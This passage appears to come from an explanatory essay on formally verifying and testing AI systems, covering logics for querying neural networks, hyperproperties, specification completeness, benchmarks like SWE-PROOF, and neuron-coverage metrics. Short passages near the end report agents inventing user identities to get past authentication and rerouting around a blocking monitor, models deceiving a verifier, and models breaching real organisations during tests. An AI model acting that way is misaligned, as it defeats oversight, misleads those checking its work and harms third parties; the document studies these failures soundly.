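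The proof relies on lengthening connections. Inserting a chain of neurons that pass a signal on, with weight 1 and constant 0, doesn't change the function the network computes. (ReLU would erase a negative signal, so a second chain can carry its absolute value and the last connection can restore the sign.) An FO(SUM) sentence is *local*, meaning its truth depends only on what the network looks like within some fixed distance of each neuron and on how often each local pattern occurs.

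Suppose a model-agnostic sentence is true of one network, N₁, and false of another, N₂. We can build two larger networks, each with a left and a right branch:

- Network A has N₁ in the left branch and N₂ in the right.
- Network B has N₂ in the left branch and N₁ in the right.

In both A and B, long chains separate N₁ and N₂ from the input and the output, and the output neuron gives the right branch a weight of 0. A therefore computes the same function as N₁, and B the same function as N₂. Since the sentence is model-agnostic, it must be true of A and false of B. But if the chains are long enough, every local pattern occurs equally often in A and B, so the sentence must have the same truth value for both. This is a contradiction, so no such sentence exists.

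*IFP(SUM)* adds recursion, which means that a definition can refer to itself. At first no neuron has a value. In each round, a neuron gets its value if all the neurons feeding into it already have theirs, and the process stops when nothing changes. One formula can therefore evaluate networks of any depth. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, also use recursion to define reachability:

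Reach(x) ← S(x) ∨ ∃y (Reach(y) ∧ E(y, x)).

In the bank's case, S(x) would mean that x is the customer chat, and E(y, x) would mean that y can hand tasks to x. The recursion finds every agent that the customer chat can reach through a chain of handovers of any length.

Unrestricted recursion can produce enormous numbers. A formula that starts with 2 and squares it in each round reaches 2^1,024, which has 309 digits, after ten rounds. Grohe and colleagues therefore define a fragment that forbids multiplying two recursively defined values. Formulas in this fragment can still evaluate networks, and evaluating any of them takes polynomial time.

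But deciding whether some input gives a network a non-zero output is NP-complete, even if the network has only one input variable. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, the fragment can't express that question. An engineer could therefore use the fragment to run any test on a network of any depth, but not to ask whether the network would fail on some untested input.

### Comparing two runs

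If an engineer already knows the right label for one picture, a single run on a slightly altered copy can show that the network isn't robust there. *Global robustness* requires any two similar inputs to get the same label, wherever they are:

∀x ∀x′ (‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(x) = class(x′)).

Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that a counterexample to this formula must be a pair of inputs, so no single run can show a violation. A property that relates several runs of the same system is called a *hyperproperty*.

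Fairness can be a hyperproperty too. Suppose a network approves a loan when i + 2s ≥ 30, where i is the applicant's income in thousands of pounds and s is 1 for men and 0 for women. With an income of £29,000, a man gets the loan and a woman doesn't. We can see the unfairness only by comparing the two decisions, since a fair network might approve both applicants or refuse both.

First-order logic can state both requirements with two quantified inputs. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, however, can refer to only one network with one input and one output. Engineers get round this with *self-composition*, which means running two copies of the network f side by side as one larger network:

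g(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′)).

A pair of runs of f is now a single run of g. For the loan network, the solver looks for an income i at which the copy with s = 1 approves and the copy with s = 0 refuses, and i = 29 is one such income. If the solver had proved that no such income existed, the network would never treat a man and a woman with the same income differently.

Boetius and Leue add a small network before the two copies and another after them, so that existing verifiers can check more complicated comparisons. One example is the requirement that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. The first small network sorts any two incomes, which ReLU neurons can do exactly because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The second subtracts the lower earner's score from the higher earner's, and the verifier tries to prove that the result is never negative.

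VNN-LIB 2.0 makes self-composition easier, because an engineer can declare two networks and state that the second is equal to the first. The solver can then reuse its results for one copy on the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make verification much more efficient. The format still supports only queries about whether any inputs satisfy all the given conditions, which is enough to search for a counterexample to a rule about all pairs of inputs.

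A search without quantifiers isn't enough for a rule such as "every refused applicant could get the loan if their income were at most £1,000 higher". A counterexample would be a refused applicant for whom *every* such increase fails, so the search would need a "for every". In first-order logic over the reals, the engineer can write the rule directly, using ∀ for the applicants followed by ∃ for the increase.

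The formula for global robustness has a different flaw. It is so strict that a network can satisfy it only by giving every input the same label, as Boetius and Leue note. Any picture can be changed into any other through a chain of pictures, each within ε of the next. The formula requires neighboring pictures in the chain to have the same label, so the first and last must have the same label too.

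*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) fixes the formula by applying it only when the network's confidence is high for at least one of the two inputs. Any input similar to a high-confidence input must then get the same label, but two similar inputs may get different labels if confidence is low for both.

The confidence is a softmax probability, which involves the exponential function. Athavale and colleagues therefore replaced softmax with linear bounds that contain it and used self-composition in Marabou, an existing verifier. If Marabou finds no counterexample within the looser bounds, the real network has none either, provided the arithmetic is exact. A counterexample it does find might exist only because the bounds are loose.

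### Failure rates and behaviour over time

A first-order formula can express "at most three messages get a bad reply", but none can express a proportion, such as "fewer than one message in a thousand gets a bad reply", for sets of every finite size. First-order formulas can't express parity for much the same reason.

The same difficulty arises over the real numbers. If F(x) is a network's error on input x, the average error over inputs from 0 to 1 is the integral of F. Grohe and colleagues proved that no first-order formula about F, even with multiplication, can express that this integral is 0. They take two finite sets of points and construct a function that is 0 except for an upward tooth at each point of the first set and a downward tooth of the same size at each point of the second. The integral is 0 exactly when the sets have equally many points. A formula expressing that the integral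 is 0 could therefore be used to express that two finite sets have the same size, which logicians have proved no first-order formula can do.

FO(SUM) can express the integral at any fixed depth by adding up the areas of the pieces. But this integral treats all inputs in the range as equally likely, and a bank's customers send some messages more often than others. The average is therefore meaningful only if someone supplies the real distribution.

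Requirements for agents often concern the order of events. *Temporal logic* adds operators such as □ ("from now on, always") and ◇ ("now or at some later time"). An engineer can write that an agent sends no payments from the moment of a stop command onwards as

□(stop → □¬send),

and that every request eventually gets an answer as

□(request → ◇answer).

A single payment after a stop command violates the first rule, so a test can expose a violation. No finite test can do this for the second rule, because the answer might still come after the test ends. Adding a deadline, such as an answer within ten steps, would let a test expose violations of the second rule too.

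Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that temporal logic of this kind can express the same properties of a sequence of events as first-order logic with variables for moments and a relation for "earlier than". The first rule, for example, becomes ∀t (Stop(t) → ∀u (u ≥ t → ¬Send(u))), where u ≥ t means that u is not earlier than t. Temporal formulas are easier to read, and model checkers have much faster algorithms for them. Neither logic can express parity, so neither can require an audit entry at every second step while leaving the other steps free.

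### "Harmful" and "relevant"

It is easy to write a first-order formula for the claim that a developer would most like to prove about a chatbot:

∀x ∀y ((Relevant(x) ∧ Reply(x, y)) → ¬Harmful(y)).

A solver can't do anything useful with the formula until someone defines Relevant and Harmful. If Harmful is undefined, the solver may interpret it in any way, including one that makes "Sorry, I can't help with that" harmful, so it can always produce a counterexample.

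A stronger logic doesn't supply a definition of "harmful". Second-order logic has quantifiers over predicates, so an engineer could write that there is some meaning of "harmful" under which no reply is harmful. That statement is true of every chatbot, because one possible meaning of "harmful" applies to nothing.

A partial definition of "harmful" helps a little. If the engineer adds a rule that any reply containing a customer's card number is harmful, the solver can search for such replies. But proving that no reply is harmful requires a definition that covers every possible reply.

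Some AI systems have requirements whose words are easy to define. For example, ACAS Xu is a set of benchmark problems based on a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions. The network takes five measurements, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction, and gives one of five pieces of advice. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a requirement that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The engineers could express "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of the five measurements.

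The relevant inputs of an image classifier are harder to define. Ideally they would be all the pictures the system will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition.

If an engineer codes "account not frozen" as 0 and "account frozen" as 1, restricting the solver to those two values can make verification much slower. Engineers usually avoid this by allowing every value from 0 to 1, but the solver may then report a counterexample with a value of 0.97, which doesn't correspond to any possible state of the account.

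For pictures, engineers usually replace "relevant" with "close to a picture in the training set". This is precise enough for a solver to try to prove that the network is robust around every training picture. A photograph of a stop sign half covered in snow may not be close to any of them, in which case the proof would not cover it.

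## How can anyone tell whether the list of properties is complete?

Suppose an engineer proves that a sorting program's output is in ascending order for every possible input. Further tests of that property would add nothing, because the proof covers every list. Yet a program that always returns an empty list also has this property, since an empty list has no two elements out of order. So even a proof that covers every input leaves open whether the properties proved rule out every behaviour the user would reject.

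The engineer might add that every number in the input must appear in the output. This rules out the empty list, but a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Requiring the output to be a permutation of the input (the same numbers, each the same number of times) rules that out too. Every list of numbers has exactly one ascending permutation, so any program that always outputs an ascending permutation of its input sorts correctly.

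Most specifications are much longer than this, and their gaps are harder to see. Hardware engineers have proved properties of chips for decades and have developed automatic checks for such gaps.

### Properties that hold for no good reason

The simplest check is for properties that are true only because the situation they describe never arises. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* that a rule about what must follow a request is satisfied *vacuously* in a system where no request ever occurs.

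Suppose the bank requires its payment software to log every approval by a supervisor:

□(approve → log).

If a bug stops approvals from ever reaching the software, the property "every approval is followed by a log" is true, and a verifier will prove it. To check for this problem, called vacuity, the engineer replaces "log" with "false" and runs the verifier again. The new formula means that approvals never reach the software. If the verifier proves that too, the original proof gave no information about logging.

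The same mistake can affect proofs about neural networks. An engineer who mixes up feet and metres might ask the solver to check a property for aircraft that are both more than 5,000 and less than 1,500 units away. No input meets both conditions, so the solver finds no counterexample and reports the property as proved. Asking the solver whether any input satisfies the assumptions would expose the mistake.

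A vacuity check can show that a property on the list does no work. It can't find a property that nobody wrote down.

### Breaking the system on purpose

To look for missing properties, engineers can make a small change to a system that satisfies the specification and run the verifier again. If the changed system, or *mutant*, still satisfies every property, the specification doesn't constrain the part they changed. *Attention-based Coverage Metrics* describes such mutations as the most common basis for measuring coverage in model checking.

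The bank's rule for revealing balances has eight cases. Suppose the engineer has proved two properties of a correct program:

- It never reveals a balance to a caller whose identity is unconfirmed.
- It always reveals the balance to a confirmed caller whose account isn't frozen.

The engineer now reverses the program's response in one case at a time.

| Case | Correct response | Property that fails if the response is reversed |
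|---|---|---|
| Identity unconfirmed (four cases) | Refuse | The rule about unconfirmed callers |
| Confirmed, account not frozen (two cases) | Reveal | The rule about accounts that aren't frozen |
| Confirmed, frozen, supervisor approved | Reveal | None |
| Confirmed, frozen, no approval | Refuse | None |

The properties cover six of the eight cases, and the other two both involve frozen accounts. The faulty program "a and not b" from earlier, which ignores supervisors, satisfies both properties because its only error is in one of those two cases.

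This is a *state-based* check, which changes the system in one state at a time. Chockler and colleagues distinguish it from a *logic-based* check, which fixes an internal signal at 0 or 1 throughout the system. If the program computes an intermediate value meaning "not frozen, or approved", fixing that value at 1 makes the program reveal the balance to every confirmed caller, and both properties still hold. Fixing it at 0 makes the program refuse everyone, which violates the second property.

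Chockler and colleagues also argue that engineers measuring coverage should change only what the system controls. A chip doesn't control its inputs, so it makes no sense to flip them.

Each mutant has to be verified separately, which takes a lot of computation when a design has millions of states. Since the mutants are nearly identical, Chockler and colleagues propose algorithms that share work between them.

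*Generation Of A Complete Set Of Properties* (2020) describes how to generate a property that the program has but the specification doesn't imply. For "a and not b", one such property is "The program never reveals the balance of a frozen account". Someone at the bank could see at once that this contradicts the rule about supervisors. If the property had been desirable, the engineer could have added it to the specification.

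### Two systems that satisfy the same properties

A more demanding check, the *determination test*, asks whether the properties leave any freedom at all. Let P(x, y) mean that output y satisfies every property when the input is x. A solver looks for values that make this formula true:

P(x, y) ∧ P(x, y′) ∧ y ≠ y′.

A solution is an input for which the specification allows two different outputs. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, the solver can return the input [2, 1] with the outputs [1, 2] and [ ], the empty list. Once the engineer adds the property that the output must be a permutation of the input, no solution exists.

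The engineer must also check that the properties are consistent. If they contradict each other, no output satisfies them all, so the solver finds no pair of outputs and the list passes the test. Proving that an actual design satisfies the properties rules out such a contradiction.

For systems with memory, x is a sequence of inputs. Take the turnstile, and suppose that the only question is whether each push turns the bar. An engineer writes two properties:

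- A push before any coin doesn't turn the bar.
- A push straight after a coin turns the bar.

The solver can return "coin, push, push", because one turnstile might lock after letting someone through while another stays unlocked. The engineer then adds the property that a push immediately after another push doesn't turn the bar. Every push is either the first input or comes immediately after a coin or a push, so the three properties now determine every response, however long the sequence.

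Chip designers use the same idea on a larger scale. For each operation, such as reading from memory, they write a property that describes it from its first clock cycle to its last. *Complete Formal Verification of a Family of Automotive DSPs*, which concerns digital signal processors, gives three conditions for a complete set. Each operation must end where the next begins, exactly one property must apply at each starting point, and the properties must determine every relevant output in every cycle. OneSpin (2020), a maker of hardware verification tools, adds a property for the state after a reset. It then follows by induction that, for any sequence of inputs, a chain of properties describes what the chip does.

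The check that some property always applies is a form of case coverage, with properties in place of tests. *Property Driven Design* calls it the "case split test" and lists it alongside tests of succession, determination and reset. Bormann's dissertation presents a completeness checker that he says finds every gap in the large properties needed for realistic circuits.

A complete list of properties can still be wrong. "The output is a permutation of the input in *descending* order" determines every output of a sorting program but describes the opposite of what the user wanted. If the bank forgets its £500 limit and specifies only that a payment goes out exactly when a supervisor approves it, the list still passes the determination test. Mutation coverage is also 100%, because every mutant that changes a payment decision violates the specification.

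### Where one right answer doesn't exist

The determination test suits chips because designers usually want one particular output in each cycle. There are exceptions, such as data lines whose values don't matter when no data are being sent. *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (2007) presents a method that finds "forgotten cases", in which no property constrains an output, and lets engineers mark the outputs they meant to leave open.

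A chatbot's wording can vary almost freely. "Sorry, I can't help with that" and "I'm afraid I can't help" may both be good replies to the same message. The solver would immediately report this difference and countless others like it, and adding properties until they allowed only one reply would make the chatbot worse.

The check could instead test whether two replies differ *in a way that matters*, but the formula would then need a precise definition of "matters", which is about as hard to supply as a definition of "harmful". Marking nearly every output as deliberately open would let the specification pass the check, but it would also hide the missing properties.

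Chockler and colleagues raised a similar objection to an earlier hardware method by Katz and others, which built the most permissive system that satisfies the specification and compared it with the actual design. The design passed only if the two behaved identically, step by step. Chockler and colleagues found this too strict because engineers want a specification to be much more abstract than the system it describes.

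The determination test can still be useful for the decisions around a chatbot. Each of the eight cases has one right answer about whether the bank's assistant may release a balance, even if there are thousands of acceptable ways to tell the customer. An engineer can therefore require a complete specification of the checker and use other methods to check the wording.

Mutation coverage works better for open-ended outputs because it doesn't require a unique answer. But a surviving mutant may be just as acceptable as the original, so a person has to judge each one. This is feasible for a few mutants of a small program. A mutant of a language model, however, might be the same network with one weight changed, and nobody could tell from that weight which property was missing from the list.

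### What aviation asks for

Aviation has dealt with this problem in its certification standards. Developers of airliner software normally follow the DO-178C standard, and its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some tests with proofs.

Under DO-178C, developers base their tests on the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests execute. Unexecuted code is a warning that they may have missed a test or a requirement, or written code that nobody asked for. A proof doesn't execute code, so developers don't get this warning from it. DO-333 therefore requires other evidence, including that the set of requirements is complete. The requirements should give the required output for every input condition and the required input conditions for every output. Developers also have to look for unintended flows of data and for code that serves no requirement.

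Under DO-333, developers still test the software on the target hardware, because a proof about a program relies on assumptions about the machine that runs it.

This precedent applies well to a small checker that limits an AI system's actions, but poorly to the system itself if nobody can list the required outputs for its inputs.

### Specifications for 500 bug fixes

Programming tasks fall between chips and chatbots in how precisely they can be specified. A bug report is written in ordinary language and may permit several repairs, but the code has precise behaviour. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and requests in Python projects. Each task comes with hidden tests that judge a proposed repair, or *patch*.

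One report described a histogram whose top was cut off. The formal specification requires the limits of the plot to contain every point and each limit to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing a plot that is far too large.

An AI agent wrote each specification with access to the developers' own repair. It also described the existing functions that the new code calls by means of *axioms*, which are assumptions about their behaviour. Ma and colleagues then put the result through a series of checks:

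- A verifier had to prove that a translation of the developers' repair satisfied the specification, and the original, faulty code had to fail.
- The pipeline changed one operator at a time in the repaired code and required most of these mutants to fail.
- Other AI agents tried to write incorrect code that satisfied the specification, and looked for correct behaviour that it forbade.
- Programs ran the existing functions on many inputs to look for violations of the axioms.

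Ma and colleagues used the benchmark to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often its patches passed the hidden tests and how often they passed a second, stricter check. The ranges cover three verification tools. EARS is a structured way of writing requirements in ordinary language.

| What the model received | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The report and the code | 85.0% | 58.2% (search for differences) |
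| The same, with instructions to write and verify its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% (proof against its own specification) |
| A correct specification in EARS | 97.8% | 80.0% (search for differences) |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% (proof against that specification) |

In the search for differences, an AI agent wrote new tests that the developers' repair passed and the model's patch failed. In the first row, these tests overturned patches for 26.8% of the 500 tasks, or about 31.5% of the patches that had passed every earlier test. Ma and colleagues mistakenly describe the 26.8% as a share of the patches that had passed.

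That is strong evidence that the hidden tests miss differences in behaviour, but weaker evidence that nearly a third of the patches were wrong. If a bug report doesn't specify what should happen for some input, a patch can handle that input differently from the developers' repair and still be acceptable.

The same problem complicates the comparison between formal specifications and EARS. Patches written from formal specifications lost 0.9 percentage points on average under the stricter check, while those written from EARS lost 17.8. But the first group was checked by proof, which accepts any behaviour the specification permits, and the second by a search, which counts any difference from the developers' repair that it can turn into a test as a failure. EARS did slightly better on the hidden tests alone. Ma and colleagues argue that proof is the stronger check because it rules out every violating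 input instead of searching for one. That's true for violations of the specification, but a fair comparison would put both groups of patches through the same search.

Giving the model a correct formal specification helped, but instructing it to write one didn't. Part of the benefit came from being told where to make the repair. When the model was given only the functions and files to change, 88.2% of its patches passed the hidden tests, compared with an average of 95.1% when it had a correct specification.

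In a separate experiment, the model had to write a specification and code that satisfied it, without submitting a patch. Only 56% of the specifications passed an audit by other AI agents. By far the most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was omitting part of the behaviour that the report required. The specifications were usually correct about the functions they did describe. A real repair often spans several files, so a model can prove everything it specified about one function and still leave the bug in another.

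When the model wrote both a specification and a patch, the specification failed the audit in 92.3% of cases where the patch failed the hidden tests and 50.5% of cases where it passed. A patch can therefore pass the tests even when the accompanying specification is inadequate. These figures don't show that one failure causes the other, because difficult tasks may lead to both bad specifications and bad patches.

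Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no one can prove that a specification matches what people meant by an informal description, and they treat the AI agents' audits as evidence, not proof.

### From prose to logic

A translation into logic can be grammatical and still mean the wrong thing. Suppose the bank says, "After a stop command, the agent must not send payments." A model might translate this as

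□(stop → ¬send),

which forbids a payment only at the moment of the command. The correct formula from earlier, □(stop → □¬send), also covers every later moment. If the agent sends a payment one step after the stop command, a verifier can still truthfully report that the first formula holds.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents based on language models. They report that leading models produce well-formed temporal logic over 90% of the time but often fail to capture the intended meaning. On one benchmark for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, GPT-4o produced valid output in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations were correct. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%.

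GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these numbers are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. A planning problem also differs from a safety rule because it describes a starting situation and a goal. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims they assess. A more lasting point is that software can easily check a formula's grammar, but passing that check is weak evidence that the formula has the intended meaning.

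They call the danger "false assurance". Readers of a test report know that somebody chose the tests, but the word "proved" in a report may discourage them from asking who chose the property.

Even correctly translated rules may cover too little. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carried out customers' transactions, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some invented user identities to get past authentication, and others found another unsafe route when the monitor blocked the first. This is only one study, but it shows why rules about single actions can't replace a property of the whole task.

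*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications against examples of right and wrong behaviour. One problem was to sort only the numbers in every third position of a list, starting with the first. For the input 9, 1, 3, 7, 8, 5, 2, the correct output is 2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 5, 9. A specification that only requires the numbers in those positions to be in order and the rest to be unchanged would also accept 0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 5, 0. As with ordinary sorting, the specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input.

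For each of 164 problems, a specification had to accept hundreds of correct examples and reject ten incorrect ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28.05% of the problems. A low score may reflect weak proofs as well as weak specifications, because an AI model also had to prove that each specification accepted the correct examples. Even when human experts wrote the specifications, the best model at writing proofs could complete all of them for only 30.49% of the problems. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a failed proof as inconclusive.

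Models may also satisfy the verifier in ways that defeat its purpose. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 openly available models on writing specifications for C programs so that a verifier could prove a given property. Some outputs deceived the verifier or ignored constraints in the code, and measured accuracy fell by about 20% once the researchers excluded them. Anyone allowed to add assumptions to a proof can make it trivial by adding a contradictory one, which is another reason to check for vacuity.

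Despite these results, models can still be useful for writing specifications. People forget requirements too, and a model may suggest a property that an engineer overlooked. But if the same model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can leave the same requirement out of all three. Having an independent person read the specification, or checking it against examples the model didn't choose, may reveal the omission.

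### Can anyone specify the world?

The most ambitious proposal for proof-based AI safety includes the system's surroundings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a *specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

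The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute statement. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how glucose levels respond to insulin, food and exercise. The specification would set a safe range, and the verifier would try to prove that the pump's doses keep a patient's glucose within it in every situation the model allows.

Completeness then depends on the assumptions as well as the properties. If the world model leaves out the effect of an infection on insulin, the dose may be dangerous even though the proof contains no errors.

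Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, so they apply to the physical world only as far as a model represents it accurately. For many of the harms that worry people most, such as biological ones, nobody has a detailed enough model or the measurements needed to set its starting conditions. He also doubted that a machine could simply carry a certificate of safety, because somebody would have to keep checking that the machine still matched the description in the proof.

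Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replied to such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Supporters argue that a world model can allow for a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting it exactly, and that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft. They don't claim certainty about the physical world, and they want to begin with limited applications, where experts can examine the assumptions.

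The reply is convincing for an insulin pump, but a cautious model can make the proof fail. If the model allows insulin sensitivity to vary widely, there may be no dose that is safe in every case. If the engineer narrows the range until the proof succeeds, the guarantee excludes some patients. For an AI system that talks to anyone about anything, it's hard to see what a useful range would be, since the model would have to include how people respond to what they read.

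Even much simpler assumptions can fail, such as the assumption that a test is isolated. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop Dalrymple's approach. The original plan included a new organisation that would train AI systems to produce models and proofs. The agency dropped this in late 2025 because general-purpose AI models were improving quickly, and shifted to tools that help people and AI systems write specifications, build mathematical models and check proofs. These tools could make the assumptions easier to inspect, but experts in medicine, power grids or banking would still have to identify any that are missing.

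## Does a high coverage score show that the relevant cases were tested?

Test reports often give coverage as the percentage of listed items, such as lines of code, that the tests reached. These items are usually parts of the system or of its description. Many different cases can pass through the same part, so tests can score 100% and still miss cases.

### Counting lines of code

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. *Branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that at least one test produces, where each "if" has two outcomes, true and false.

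Suppose the bank's programmer writes the rule for revealing a balance like this (a, identity confirmed; b, account frozen; c, supervisor approved):

1. Set "allow" to false.
2. If a is true, set "allow" to true.
3. If b is true, set "allow" to c.
4. Return "allow".

A single test with a, b and c all true executes every statement and passes. A second test with all three false takes the other branch at both decisions and also passes, so the two tests give 100% statement and branch coverage. Neither test exposes the mistake in step 3. If the account is frozen and a supervisor has approved, the program reveals the balance to a caller who hasn't proved their identity.

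### Counting neurons

Statement coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. In 2017 Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead, in a paper on a testing tool called DeepXplore. A test activates a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold, and

neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates) / (all neurons).

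For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network adds the two results, so its output is |x₁ − x₂|. The specification requires an output of at most 0.9.

With a threshold of 0, the test (0.6, 0.4) activates the first neuron and (0.4, 0.6) activates the second, so neuron coverage is 100%. Both tests give an output of 0.2 and pass. But the input (1, 0) gives an output of 1, which breaks the requirement. The violations lie near two corners of the input square and cover 1% of its area. A solver that checks all inputs at once finds one immediately.

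Counting combinations of neuron states doesn't fix this. The DeepCT criterion applies pairwise coverage to the on/off states of neurons in the same layer. Two neurons have four combinations of states. The tests above cover two of them, and (0.5, 0.5) covers a third, in which both neurons are off. A solver can prove that the fourth is impossible, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. The three tests therefore cover every combination that can occur and still miss the fault. Inputs that turn the first neuron on don't form a uniform class, because the network computes x₁ − x₂ for all of them, and that output is acceptable at (0.6, 0.4) but too large at (1, 0).

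Researchers have proposed dozens of finer scores, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes the main ones. The table shows some of them for the same network, assuming that each neuron's outputs on the training inputs filled the range from 0 to 0.8.

| Score | What counts as an item | Tests that reach the maximum and miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | Each quarter of a neuron's training range | (0.1, 0), (0.3, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.7, 0) and the same four reversed |
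| Strong activation coverage | An output above a neuron's training range | (0.85, 0) and (0, 0.85) |
| Boundary coverage | An output above or below that range | The same two, since ReLU never goes below 0 |
| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | Being the most active neuron in the layer | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) |

*Surprise coverage* starts from the idea that a good suite should range from inputs that resemble the training data to inputs that are very different. A simple version is

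surprise(x) = distance from the neuron outputs for x to the nearest neuron outputs seen in training.

The tester chooses an upper limit, divides the range from 0 to that limit into equal buckets, and counts the buckets that the tests reach. With a limit of 0.1 and two buckets, the tests (0.82, 0) and (0.87, 0) have surprises of 0.02 and 0.07, so they reach both buckets and pass. With a limit of 0.2 and four buckets, a test has to produce an output above 0.95 to reach the last bucket, and such a test exposes the fault. Whether full coverage exposes the fault therefore depends on a limit that the tester has to choose before knowing where the fault is.

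### Do higher scores go with more faults found?

Suites with higher scores might still tend to find more faults, but the survey, which covers 89 papers published between October 2017 and April 2025, concludes that current scores often correlate only weakly with error detection. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites six critical studies from 2019 to 2024. The title of one, by Dong and colleagues, states its main finding: *There is limited correlation between coverage and robustness for deep neural networks*.

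Some of the evidence for these scores came from a weak kind of experiment, in which researchers added error-causing inputs to a test suite and checked whether its coverage rose. Adding almost any new inputs can raise coverage, so a rise doesn't show that the score depends on errors. The survey lists nine studies that used this method and five that avoided the problem by keeping the size of the suite constant.

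The survey also describes some better results. In one comparison, surprise-based measures detected errors better than scores based on neuron outputs. Shi and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The agents tended to earn lower rewards on test sets that covered more of the possible states, and choosing tests to cover more states made error detection more effective. State coverage counts the situations an agent meets, so it's closer to case coverage than a count of neurons is.

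It's hard to know how far these results generalise, because 64 of the 89 papers used MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits.

### Neuron coverage on language models

Ren and colleagues ran the most thorough trial on language models. They tested seven coverage scores: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, two versions of a score based on how neurons in a layer vary together, and one based on causal links between neurons. The models were BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2 and T5, with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks included sorting news by topic, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, translating and summarising. Because a text has many tokens, they averaged each neuron's output over all of them.

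The first experiment tested whether the scores respond to failures. For each classification task, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a harmless change, such as "How" to "Htow", that didn't change the model's answer. The other had a similar change, such as "medicine" to "medicwne", that made the answer wrong. If a score tracks failures, adding the failing copies to the suite should raise it much more than adding the harmless ones.

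The table gives the average rise for BERT and its relatives, in percentage points.

| Score | Rise from harmless copies | Rise from failing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Boundary coverage | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Strong activation coverage | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Causal links | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Across all the models and settings, the average difference was between 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons that the researchers could test. So most of these scores do change when a suite contains failures, but by far too little for anyone to tell from the score whether a suite contains any.

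The problem in the two-neuron example also occurs in BERT, on a larger scale. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already gave 100.0% neuron coverage (rounded). BERT classified all of those texts correctly but misclassified each one after a small edit.

Adding tests lowered one of the scores, which measures how much the neurons' outputs vary. Variance falls when new values are close to the average. For example, outputs of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.25, and adding an output of 0.5 reduces it to 0.17. A revised version skips any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests.

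The scores were much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with suites of slightly altered copies of a few of them, and the scores ranked the suites in the expected order in 44 of 55 comparisons. In another experiment, a suite drawn from two categories should have scored higher than an equally large suite from one category, which should have scored higher than a suite half its size. The scores followed this order in 30 of 33 comparisons. A developer could therefore use such a score to notice that a suite consists mostly of near-duplicates.

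The last experiment used coverage to guide a search for failures. A program repeatedly altered 1,000 starting texts, for example by swapping in synonyms, and kept any new text that raised coverage as a starting point for further changes. Each method produced 10,000 texts:

| Guidance | Texts that the model misclassified |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
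| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Guidance from all three scores found 29% more failures than random changes, so it seems a little harsh that Ren and colleagues call the improvement slight. However, each method got the same number of texts rather than the same computing time. The search with all three scores took about 265 seconds, but the paper gives no time for the random search, which might have found as many failures in that time by trying more texts.

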